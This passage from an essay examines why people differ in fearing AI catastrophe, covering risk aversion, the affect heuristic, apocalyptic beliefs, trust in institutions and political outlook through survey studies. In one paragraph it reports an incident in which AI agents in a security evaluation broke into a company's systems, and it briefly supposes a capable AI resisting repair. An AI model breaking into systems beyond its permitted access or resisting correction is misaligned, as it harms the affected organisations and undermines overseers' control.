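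The researchers then described a company considering whether to adopt AI, and they varied the chance that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed from 100% down to 30%. Men and women supported adoption about equally when a net gain in jobs was certain. When the chance was 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. If respondents accepted the stated odds, this gap is hard to explain by different beliefs about how likely a net gain was. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* adds that women's support for government regulation depended on the projected job losses, while men's barely changed.

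The experiment does not prove that risk aversion caused the gap, because the researchers could randomly assign the odds but not people's attitudes to risk. Women are more likely to hold clerical and service jobs that AI could disrupt, so the same chance of job losses may threaten them more. Lowering the chance of a net gain also makes adoption worse on average, so even a risk-neutral person should support it less.

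The difference between men and women on the lottery question may partly reflect how much they like certainty, rather than a general difference in caution. *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* pooled 54 studies, with about 7,000 participants, that used a test in which people choose between pairs of gambles. Fewer than 10% of the studies found a difference between men and women, and the difference in the pooled data was negligible. Differences were more common in tests that offered a safe option, as the lottery question does with its guaranteed $1,000. A difference in how much people like certainty would also fit the experiment, in which the gap in support disappeared once a net gain in jobs was certain.

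How dangerous people think AI is could also influence the policies they prefer. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a nationally representative 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to test whether perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced forms of it. The analysis controlled for factors including gender, income and political orientation, but not risk aversion, so it cannot separate the effect of perceived danger from that of caution. Isolating the effect of caution on policy preferences requires measuring both and comparing people who think AI is equally dangerous, which Jason Jones could not do with his data.

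Research on intolerance of uncertainty bears less directly on P(doom). *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine, recruited through social networks in July 2023. Those who were less tolerant of uncertainty were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The questions about fear included one on robots that make their own decisions, but none were about the probability of harm. The respondents answered all the questions at one time, so the results cannot establish that intolerance of uncertainty caused the fear.

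Another survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people how predictable they thought AI's consequences for society were, and how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. An ambiguity-averse person who found AI unpredictable might well want more regulation. But the predictability question measures how uncertain AI seems to people, not how much they dislike uncertainty, and someone could find AI unpredictable without being bothered by it.

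No published study appears to have measured ambiguity aversion and P(doom) in the same people. Risk aversion is not a suitable substitute for ambiguity aversion, because the two were negatively correlated in a representative sample of American households. A direct test would give people Ellsberg's choice between an urn with known proportions of colored balls and one with unknown proportions, ask for their P(doom) and the range they consider plausible, and then ask whether they would delay AI if the chance of catastrophe were known to be 5%. If caution affects only decisions, people who prefer the urn with known proportions might be more willing to delay AI when its risks are unclear, but their P(doom) should be no higher than other people's.

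## Is fear of AI part of a general view of technology and the future?

People who are relaxed about AI may be technology optimists, who generally expect new technologies to do more good than harm. People who fear AI may expect the future to go badly whatever happens in computing. Either outlook could be the common cause of a person's answers to the cruxes.

Technology optimism differs from an interest in technology, since someone who builds computers for fun can still believe that social media has made life worse. It also differs from a hopeful temperament, which leads people to expect good things in their own lives and may have little to do with machines. Optimism about AI alone is too narrow to count, since a fan of AI may oppose nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Explaining people's beliefs about AI by their optimism about AI would also be circular. To test the explanation properly,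 researchers would ask people about vaccines, nuclear power and gene-edited crops, then check whether their answers predict their views on AI.

### The affect heuristic

The "affect heuristic" is psychologists' theory of how liking a technology could influence what people believe about it. Affect is a quick feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Working out how risky nuclear power is requires knowing about accident rates, radiation and waste. Most people consult their feeling about nuclear power instead, so if they dislike it, they say its risks are high and its benefits are low.

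People often rate riskier things as less beneficial. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* cites research in which people judged motorcycles and nuclear power to be very risky and of little benefit, and antibiotics and vaccines to be highly beneficial. These ratings are moderately stable over two years, so they reflect more than a passing mood. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* that, in reality, risks and benefits sometimes rise together. One likely reason is that societies tend to abandon things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things they keep are often very useful.

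Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the theory in two experiments, published in 2000. In one, people judged risks and benefits under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse relationship between the two became stronger. In the other, people read information meant to change how they felt about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives (Slovic, *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, 2009). Those who read only that a technology had large benefits tended to judge its risks to be lower. Reading that a technology was risky likewise lowered people's opinion of its benefits.

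Efendic and colleagues repeated the second experiment in two larger studies and found the same strong inverse relationship, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it was riskier. If this holds for AI, someone who decides that chatbots are overhyped will not become more afraid of them.

The original correlation of −0.74 probably overstates how strongly individuals' judgements of risk and benefit are correlated. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.92 to −0.30, is about what one would expect from 12 data points. These may be group averages, since three technologies and four kinds of information (high or low risk, high or low benefit) would give 12 groups, and averaging removes most of the variation between people. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a study of illegal file sharing, reports a much weaker average correlation of −0.12 for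 Finucane's ratings of a wide range of activities. In its own data, the correlations were −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books.

The affect heuristic could still explain some of the correlation between beliefs about AI. Suppose a woman reads that AI helped discover a new antibiotic. She has learned nothing about whether people could control a very powerful AI or whether governments would respond well to a dangerous one. But if the story makes her like AI more, she may become more confident about both, without inferring either belief from the other.

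Timelines are harder to explain this way, because the arrival of powerful AI is not obviously good or bad news. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), members of the public rated 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. How strongly they expected a development was not significantly correlated with how risky (0.15) or beneficial (0.28) they thought it would be. Their ratings of risk and benefit were negatively correlated (−0.52).

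That −0.52 comes from comparing topics, not people. If everyone agreed that AI weapons are dangerous and of little use, and that AI translation is safe and useful, risk and benefit would have a strong inverse correlation across topics even though nobody was more optimistic than anyone else. Technology optimism can be a common cause only if people who see less risk than average in one application also see less in the others.

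### Expecting the end of the world

A gloomy view of the future in general could also make people fear AI. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2026), Billet, White and colleagues developed a questionnaire about the apocalypse through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious.

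The questionnaire covers five dimensions of belief about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much personal control the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents in the main survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

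This figure is not a P(doom). Billet told the German broadcaster DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a different group of researchers asked Americans how likely human extinction is this century, and the median estimate was 5%. Both results can be right even if everyone means extinction, because a median of 5% allows almost half of the respondents to give much higher figures.

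Billet and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five categories of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, namely spending 10% of national income, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

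People who expected the world to end soon, or expected humans to cause its end, saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing. People who expected a good outcome tolerated more risk but also supported extreme measures more, which puzzled the researchers. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that these beliefs about the end of the world still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

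There is little evidence about AI itself. Only about 280 people, a fifth of the sample, would have answered questions about technological risk, and that category combined AI with disinformation. Nobody rated more than one category, so the survey cannot show whether the same people fear both AI and nuclear war.

StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, which corresponds to a loading of about 0.39. If these beliefs were the only common cause of two such fears, and the same combination of beliefs affected both equally, ratings of the two risks would correlate at about 0.39 × 0.39, or 0.15. That would be too weak to count as a link in Field's survey of AI professionals, where the threshold was 0.25.

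Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear weapons or biological threats, so a general expectation of disaster could explain only part of their disagreement about AI.

### Researchers' hopes and worries

AI researchers are a useful test of technology optimism because most of them have chosen to spend their careers on it. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London compared their survey of researchers with earlier polls of the UK public. They found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public in 2023. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. The gap was widest on whether AI could improve people's lives at all: 36% of the public thought it could not, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

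The two groups differed much less about harms. Both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the three most common ways AI could hurt people. If researchers simply liked AI more, one might expect them to recognise fewer of its dangers as well as more of its benefits. However, the groups could agree on which harms matter and still disagree about how bad they are. The comparison is also rough, because the researchers worked in 92 countries and only about 5% of the 99,516 people invited completed the survey.

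Asked an open question about their greatest worry, about 3% of researchers named existential risk and 4% mentioned alignment or control, which includes the fear that AI will not follow human values. O'Donovan and colleagues had no answers from the public to the same question, so the survey cannot show whether researchers worry about extinction more or less than the public does.

Almost a quarter of the responses concerned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use. Someone with a high opinion of technology can easily worry about these problems, because people are to blame for them. The fear that an AI will pursue dangerous goals of its own is about the technology itself, so it might be harder to combine with optimism about technology.

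Working in industry is a crude sign of enthusiasm for AI, and researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that existential risk was the main worry of about 3% of researchers in both academia and industry. At most 23% of the respondents worked in industry, and 3% of that group is only about 25 people, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

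Bao and colleagues, whose survey of AI scientists O'Donovan and colleagues discuss, grouped people by their pattern of answers about AI's risks and benefits.

| Type of respondent | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

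"Sceptical" here means doubtful about AI, not doubtful about the danger of catastrophe. If the positive group saw mainly benefits and the sceptical group mainly risks, about 30% of people in each survey fitted the pattern that the affect heuristic predicts. The ambivalent made up 21% of the public and 41% of the scientists. A single scale from liking to disliking AI would therefore describe the public somewhat better than the scientists, although many people in both surveys do not fit it.

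Some evidence suggests that the affect heuristic applies to experts too. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that both groups tended to see less benefit in AI when they saw more risk, although risk had less influence on experts' overall opinion of AI. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found that how closely people linked risk and benefit varied with cognitive reflection, the ability to question an intuitive answer before giving it. Results from the general public may therefore be a poor guide to a group selected for technical ability.

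### Enthusiasts who fear AI

The hardest cases for technology optimism to explain are people who fear AI more than almost anyone but admire most other technology. Yudkowsky, whose P(doom) is close to 100%, founded an institute in 2000 to speed up the creation of superintelligent AI, and only later came to think that such AI would probably kill everyone. Dario Amodei, one of the AI company heads who have mentioned risks of 10–25%, has argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Amodei's company sells AI, so his enthusiasm is weaker evidence of a disposition than Yudkowsky's was.

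People with these views have a reason for treating AI as an exception. Engineers made aircraft and boilers safe largely by studying the ones that crashed or exploded. That method works only if people survive the accident and the machine doesn't resist repair. A person can expect the method to keep working for new medicines and reactors but believe it would fail for an AI more capable than its makers. Their fear of AI would then come from a specific argument about AI, and they could still expect enormous benefits from any AI that people could control.

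Optimism about technology could still modestly reduce worry about AI, even though some prominent optimists are worried. Suppose optimism and worry about AI correlate at −0.3 and both follow a bell curve. About 40% of people with above-average optimism would still worry more than the average person. Among millions of technology enthusiasts, it would be easy to find a few dozen who were terrified of AI, and they would be more likely than other enthusiasts to write books about it.

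A disposition can also lose much of its predictive power in a group whose members nearly all share it. Suppose technology optimism correlates at −0.4 with worry about AI in the general public, but varies only half as much among AI researchers because few people who dislike technology join the field. Even if optimism affected researchers' worry as much as everyone else's, the correlation among researchers would fall to about −0.21. A survey of a hundred experts could easily miss a correlation that small, and optimism would explain little of their disagreement.

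### How one expectation can raise both hope and fear

Hope and fear also depend on how powerful a person expects AI to become. In the invented example below, three people estimate the chance that AI will far exceed human abilities this century, and the chances that such AI would bring enormous benefits or a catastrophe. For simplicity, neither outcome can happen without such AI.

| | AI far exceeds humans | Benefits, if it does | Catastrophe, if it does | Overall chance of benefits | Overall chance of catastrophe |
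|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 60% | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| Ben | 80% | 60% | 20% | 48% | 16% |
| Carla | 80% | 75% | 5% | 60% | 4% |

Ann and Ben agree completely about what powerful AI would do, but Ben is 16 times more hopeful and 16 times more fearful because he thinks it is much more likely to arrive. Carla, the technology optimist, has more hope and less fear than Ben, as the affect heuristic would predict. But her P(doom), the overall chance she gives to catastrophe, is still four times Ann's.

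Hope and fear will rise together in a group where people differ mainly as Ann and Ben do, but more hope will go with less fear where they differ mainly as Ben and Carla do. If both kinds of disagreement are common, hope and fear could be almost uncorrelated even though both influences are strong. Researchers could not separate the two influences by asking only about overall hopes and fears, but they could by asking what people expect if powerful AI arrives.

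The University College London survey provides some evidence of the first pattern. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and, according to Tech Brew (2025), to see more benefits than risks overall. Researchers who rejected inevitability worried about hype more often (10% compared with 2%).

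These are averages for two large groups, so the researchers who worried about extinction may not be the same people who wanted faster development. Even among those who thought AGI was inevitable, about 95% named a main worry other than extinction. The survey also included no definition of AGI and no question about how powerful it would be.

Fear of AI may depend more on what people expect powerful AI to do to the world than on whether they expect it to arrive. In the 2023 forecasting project, the sceptical and concerned groups largely agreed that AI would outperform humans at most cognitive work by 2100, but the concerned group gave a higher probability to explosive economic growth, which many technology enthusiasts would welcome.

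## Does trust in institutions lower the perceived danger?

Almost nobody can inspect an advanced AI system or decide whether a company should release it, so most people rely on others to keep AI safe. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* distinguishes risks that people control themselves from risks that employers, regulators or experts control for them. When others control the risk and the technology is hard to understand, people use their trust in whoever is in control as a clue to whether the risk is manageable.

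Trust could therefore affect several cruxes at once. A trusting person may expect companies to test their systems carefully, governments to cooperate on limits, and people in power to act on warnings. Expectations about society's response seem to matter, since some concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting project lowered their forecasts because of policy responses to AI.

Suppose a company has built an AI system with dangerous goals. Catastrophe follows only if the company fails to notice these goals before release and governments then fail to contain the system. The table gives invented estimates for four people.

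| Whom the person trusts | Company notices in time | Governments contain it if not | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| Companies only | 90% | 40% | 6% |
| Governments only | 60% | 80% | 8% |
| Neither | 60% | 40% | 24% |

The person who trusts neither companies nor governments thinks catastrophe is 12 times as likely as the person who trusts both does. If people had a general tendency to trust or distrust institutions, more of them would trust both or neither. Their answers about companies and governments would then correlate, and their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe would vary more widely.

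### Competence and motives

*Tangled Webs of Trust*, a study of public trust in risk regulation, separates trust in an organisation's ability to protect the public (competence-based trust) from trust in its motives (motive-based trust). A person may think a company's engineers are excellent and still expect its managers to release an unsafe system to beat a rival. Another may think a regulator is sincere but unable to hire anyone who understands AI. People need both kinds of trust to expect careful testing.

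Trust in AI companies' competence can also raise P(doom). Someone who thinks the companies are extremely capable but reckless may expect them to build superhuman AI soon and find that alarming. Someone who thinks the companies are incompetent may worry less, because they don't expect the companies to ever build anything so dangerous. A survey question such as "How much do you trust technology companies?" does not distinguish between these people.

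Public trust in companies and governments to manage AI is fairly low. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* describes it as often "low to middling". Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, which draws on 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, concludes that people trust neither companies nor governments alone to regulate AI effectively. Many people may therefore be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

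### When trust alarms people

People who trust regulators may feel calmer because they believe someone competent is watching. Trust in scientists could alarm or reassure people, depending on which scientists they hear. Geoffrey Hinton's high P(doom) gives people who trust him reason to be alarmed. But few of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so people who trust those researchers have reason to feel calmer.

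Distrust of AI companies could also raise or lower a person's P(doom). Someone who distrusts the companies may expect them to behave recklessly and so think catastrophe more likely. But some heads of these companies have warned of catastrophe themselves, and a distrustful person may dismiss those warnings as advertising for a powerful product.

### Trust in AI in Britain and Japan

For *Beyond the machine* (2026), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 1,040 people in the United Kingdom and 2,195 in Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their trust in AI from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), and the average was 2.48 in the UK and 3.41 in Japan.

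They then used linear regression to estimate how much trust in AI differs with each answer when the other answers are the same. The table shows this difference for each extra point on other seven-point scales, in the fullest model that included every respondent.

| Predictor | Japan | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in university scientists | +0.252 | +0.097 |
| Trust in government | +0.140 | +0.102 |
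| Trust in people generally | +0.111 | +0.094 |
| Optimism about AI | +0.219 | +0.370 |
| Agreement that "AI scares me" | −0.097 | −0.160 |
| Knowing how AI can help them | +0.070 | +0.020 |

All of these results were statistically significant except the last UK figure. In both countries, university graduates trusted AI about 0.2 points less than others. Sex, household finances and willingness to take risks made no clear difference, and political position mattered only in the UK, where people further to the right trusted AI slightly more. The full model accounted for 27% of the variation in trust in AI in Japan and 38% in the UK.

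In Japan, a person who rated their trust in university scientists at 6 out of 7 would trust AI about one point more than someone who rated it at 2, if their other answers were the same. In the UK, the difference would be about 0.4 points. Some of this may come from how people tend to use rating scales, because the questions about scientists and AI had the same format. The result for optimism is partly circular, because the optimism scale includes comfort with AI in daily life, which is close to trusting it.

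In Japan, working people who expected AI to replace them trusted it slightly more (0.072 per point), but there was no clear relationship in the UK. Pickering and colleagues suggest this is because Japan's labour shortages make automation look necessary. It may also be that people who think AI could do their job must see it as competent, whatever they think of the motives behind it.

The different kinds of trust were only moderately related. In Japan, the other predictors together accounted for at most 30% of the variation in any one kind of trust (calculated from the published variance inflation factors, which measure this overlap). No two kinds could therefore have correlated at more than about 0.54, the square root of that proportion. The limit for the UK is about 0.68. If a general disposition to trust were the only thing connecting two kinds of trust, and affected both equally strongly,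 it would account for at most 54% of the variation in each in Japan. People who trust scientists do not always trust governments, so a single level of trust would explain only part of why expectations of different institutions go together.

### Are trusting people less afraid?

Pickering and colleagues used fear of AI as a predictor, so they did not report whether trusting people were less afraid. Their results still allow an estimate, because adding fear to the model changed the coefficients for trust. Dividing the change in each trust coefficient by the coefficient for fear gives the difference in fear associated with each extra point of trust.

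In the UK, adding fear to the model lowered the coefficient for trust in government from 0.136 to 0.118. Fear's own coefficient was −0.234, and dividing the drop of 0.018 by 0.234 gives about 0.08, so each extra point of trust in government went with about 0.08 points less fear. The same calculation for Japan gives about 0.05 points less.

Trust in scientists had a different relationship with fear. In Japan, the coefficient for trust in scientists rose from 0.278 to 0.289 when fear entered the model with a coefficient of −0.107, which implies that each extra point of trust went with about 0.10 points more fear. In the UK, trust in scientists was almost unrelated to fear.

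These results fit the idea that trust in government calms people while trust in scientists can alarm them, but the relationships are weak. Even a four-point difference in trust in scientists would be associated with only 0.4 points more fear on a seven-point scale. The statement "AI scares me" also measures how afraid people feel rather than how likely they think harm is.

Trust in other people may have little to do with views of AI. In *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated* (2023), Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues gave 90 young men in China a personality scale measuring trust in people. They also asked how much the men trusted AI in general and how much they trusted products such as Siri and self-driving cars. Neither measure of trust in AI correlated significantly with trust in people, and the correlations were close to zero.

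However, with Montag and colleagues' sample of 90, a correlation must be at least about 0.21 to reach significance, so they would probably have missed a weaker relationship like the one in Pickering and colleagues' survey. There, people whose trust in others was one standard deviation higher had trust in AI that was only 0.14 standard deviations higher in Japan and 0.11 higher in the UK. Montag and colleagues also used different rating scales for people and AI, which reduces the risk of a correlation that comes only from how people tend to answer.

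### Who wants regulation?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* examined how trust relates to policy preferences in a larger and more recent survey, conducted in December 2025 among 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28. One model included perceived risk, trust and ideology, as well as age, education, income and other characteristics.

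| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| Sees AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, compared with the reverse | +0.634 |
| High trust in technology firms, compared with low | +0.133 |
| High trust in government, compared with low | +0.123 |
| Left-wing, compared with centre | +0.088 |
| Right-wing, compared with centre | −0.044 |

Only the difference for perceived risk was clearly larger than chance would produce. Education and income mattered about as much as perceived risk, with differences of 0.661 and 0.623 between the high and low groups.

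The result doesn't rule out that trust influences how dangerous AI seems, because the model compares people who have the same view of AI's risk. If distrust of technology firms made people want regulation only by making AI seem riskier, holding perceived risk constant would remove the whole effect. The coefficient for trust would be close to zero even if trust were an important cause of concern.

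Trust made more difference to who people thought should write the rules. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals, some from government authorities and some from technology firms. Those with high trust in government preferred government rules more strongly than those with low trust. People who trusted technology firms preferred government rules less strongly, but still slightly favoured them over the firms' rules.

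*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found a clearer role for trust in 2023 data from the United States. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. The apparent conflict over companies may be due to differences between the questions, since someone who trusts AI companies can agree that AI requires some regulation and still oppose a ban.

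Like caution, trust makes support for regulation a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. A woman who trusts her government has more reason to want it to act, even if that trust also makes her expect a good outcome. Her neighbour may think AI will probably kill everyone but oppose a new agency because he expects companies to capture it. In a survey about regulation, she would look more concerned than he would.

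### Does fear cause distrust?

Fear of AI could cause distrust instead of resulting from it. Someone convinced by a theoretical argument that advanced AI would kill everyone will probably conclude that the companies trying to build it are reckless. That distrust would come from a belief about AI, so measuring it would reveal nothing about the person's general disposition to trust institutions.

Researchers have modeled the link between trust and perceived risk in both directions. *From institutional trust to AI adoption*, which concerns government AI services in China, models trust in institutions as lowering perceived risk. *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making*, which concerns young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, models perceived risk as lowering trust in AI. Both could be right, because trust in institutions and trust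 in AI are different, but a correlation from a single survey is consistent with either direction.

Reverse causation is a greater problem for findings about trust in technology firms than for Pickering and colleagues' findings about trust in people and government. Fear of AI could easily make someone distrust OpenAI, but it is unlikely to make them think that most people are untrustworthy. In the seven-country survey, respondents answered the trust questions after reading about AI's benefits and risks in work, policing and war, which could also have changed how much they trusted the firms.

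An experiment provides some evidence that trust can reduce perceived risk. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, showed 1,256 people different versions of an AI financial adviser, some more human-like than others. Overall, people who saw the adviser as more human-like tended to trust it more, both emotionally and in its ability, and through this trust they tended to rate its advice as less risky to follow. But among people who knew a lot about finance, those who saw it as more human-like tended to rate the risk higher. The researchers varied the adviser's design, not trust itself, so something else about the design could have changed people's judgements. The different result for knowledgeable people also suggests that findings about the public may not apply to AI experts.

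A single event can change trust and fear together, without any lasting disposition linking them. In August 2026, for example, METR reported that AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report gave readers reason to become less confident that people can control AI systems and that companies test them safely. Existing trust could still affect how readers interpreted the incident, since someone who already distrusted OpenAI might see proof of carelessness where a more trusting reader saw a mistake the company would learn from.

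Pickering and colleagues' survey and the seven-country survey both took place before 2026, so neither can show how that year's incidents affected trust. To tell whether fear causes distrust or distrust causes fear, researchers would have to question the same people before and after an incident. If fear causes distrust, the people who were most afraid beforehand should lose the most trust in AI companies. If distrust causes fear, fear should increase most among those who trusted the companies least beforehand.

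## Do political and cultural outlooks predict concern about AI?

Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI seems to depend partly on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term, Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Politics might likewise affect how dangerous people think AI is.

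### Cultural theory and identity protection

In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to worry about partly according to how they think society should work. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan later developed this idea into a theory called cultural cognition, which places people on two scales. One runs from hierarchy (rank and role should decide who has wealth and authority) to equality. The other runs from individualism (people should look after themselves without help or interference) to community (society should protect everyone's welfare even if this limits personal choice).

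Kahan's proposed mechanism is identity protection. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so being wrong does that person almost no harm, while disagreeing with friends and colleagues about it can do a great deal. So once an opinion marks membership in a group, people tend to accept evidence for it easily and look for faults in evidence against it, usually without noticing. In one of Kahan's experiments, people were much more likely to regard a scientist with excellent credentials as an expert on climate change if the scientist's conclusion matched the view common in their own cultural group.

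The theory grew partly out of a 1994 study in which James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white men in the United States rated a wide range of hazards as less risky than white women and people of other races did. Most of the gap came from about 30% of the white men, who gave very low ratings and tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than other people. Kahan and colleagues later found that the low ratings of environmental risks came mainly from white men who favoured hierarchy and individualism. They argued that such men often owe their status to business and industry, so a claim that industry is dangerous threatens that status.

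This theory suggests that hierarchical individualists, who are mostly on the political right, should play down the dangers of AI, because taking them seriously would justify restrictions on business. But another line of psychological research holds that conservatives are more sensitive to threat and uncertainty than liberals, in which case an unfamiliar and powerful technology should worry them more.

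### Conservatives and AI before ChatGPT

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found support for the second prediction. In their first study, 400 American online workers read a short introduction to AI that mentioned the danger of job losses and the possibility of AI becoming more intelligent than humans, developing its own goals and hurting people. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it was to rely on AI for medical diagnosis, for driverless cars and in general. They also rated how socially conservative they were.

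Among people of the same age, sex, income and education, those one standard deviation more conservative rated the risk of AI in medical diagnosis 0.14 standard deviations higher and the risk of driverless cars 0.22 higher. The difference for AI in general was only 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. On its own, conservatism accounted for about 2% of the variation in perceived risk for diagnosis, 5% for cars and 0.1% for AI in general.

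Castelo and Ward suspect that the general question made people think of harmless uses, such as music recommendations, as well as dangerous ones. A later study of 502 people fits this explanation, since conservatives saw more risk than liberals in AI that drives cars (0.27) but not in AI that recommends music (0.04). But participants in the first study had just read that AI might turn against humanity. If conservatives were especially sensitive to threats, that warning should have produced a clear difference on the general question too.

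In another study, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatives trusted it slightly less with important tasks (a coefficient of −0.04). The published standard errors are about the size they would be if all 11,259 ratings came from different people, so this result is probably less certain than it looks.

Women rated the risks 7 to 11 points higher than men did on the 100-point scales. Politics is a poor explanation for this difference, because American women lean towards the Democrats and liberals were less worried than conservatives at the time.

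All five studies were about specific uses of AI rather than machines more capable than people. Castelo and Ward also acknowledge that conservatives may have disliked AI companies such as Google and Facebook, which were seen as liberal. If so, conservatives might worry less about AI once those companies moved closer to a Republican president.

### Individualists, egalitarians and AI

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues measured individualism and egalitarianism directly, using questions adapted from Kahan's. They surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, along with 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI and mostly worked in technical jobs. They also measured general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", which is discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop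 it.

Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as they are of most technologies. Egalitarians were also more supportive, although they tend to be wary of other new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to be fairer than the people they replace. Risk-averse people were more supportive as well. Jason Jones found the opposite when he asked people about their willingness to take risks. The results may differ because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared people with the same level of techno-skepticism.

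When the researchers removed the links between all four values and people's answers, the share of variation that their model explained fell from 26% to 11% for expected benefits to society, and from 20% to 8% for support for government regulation. However, one of the techno-skepticism questions was whether technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". A person who agrees has nearly stated an opinion about AI already, so some of the values' explanatory power comes from asking almost the same question twice.

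Conservatives were less supportive of using AI in general but more supportive of using it to predict crime and control weapons. Sensitivity to threat doesn't easily explain this, because an autonomous weapon is at least as dangerous as a driverless car. Conservatives may have been judging AI by who would use it and for what, as cultural theory would predict. They also saw less benefit in AI, yet were less supportive of government regulation. A person's political outlook can therefore make them both less favorable toward AI and less willing to have it regulated.

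### How the parties changed places

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentage of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards that party.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
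| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became widely known, concern rose about equally in both parties, by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Over the next three years, it fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. Concern had been 14 points higher among Republicans in 2021, but by 2026 it was seven points higher among Democrats.

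Nearly all of the change since 2023 came from the ends of the political spectrum. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while the views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll also found growing concern on the left, with the share of liberals who were extremely or very worried about AI up 13 points in two years.

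### Extinction, regulation and a pause

The question about concern and excitement covers everything from chatbots to job losses, but other surveys have focused on humanity's survival. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports a nationally representative poll from April 2025 on whether AI would threaten the future of humanity. In September 2026, Politico asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity, and The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 vote.

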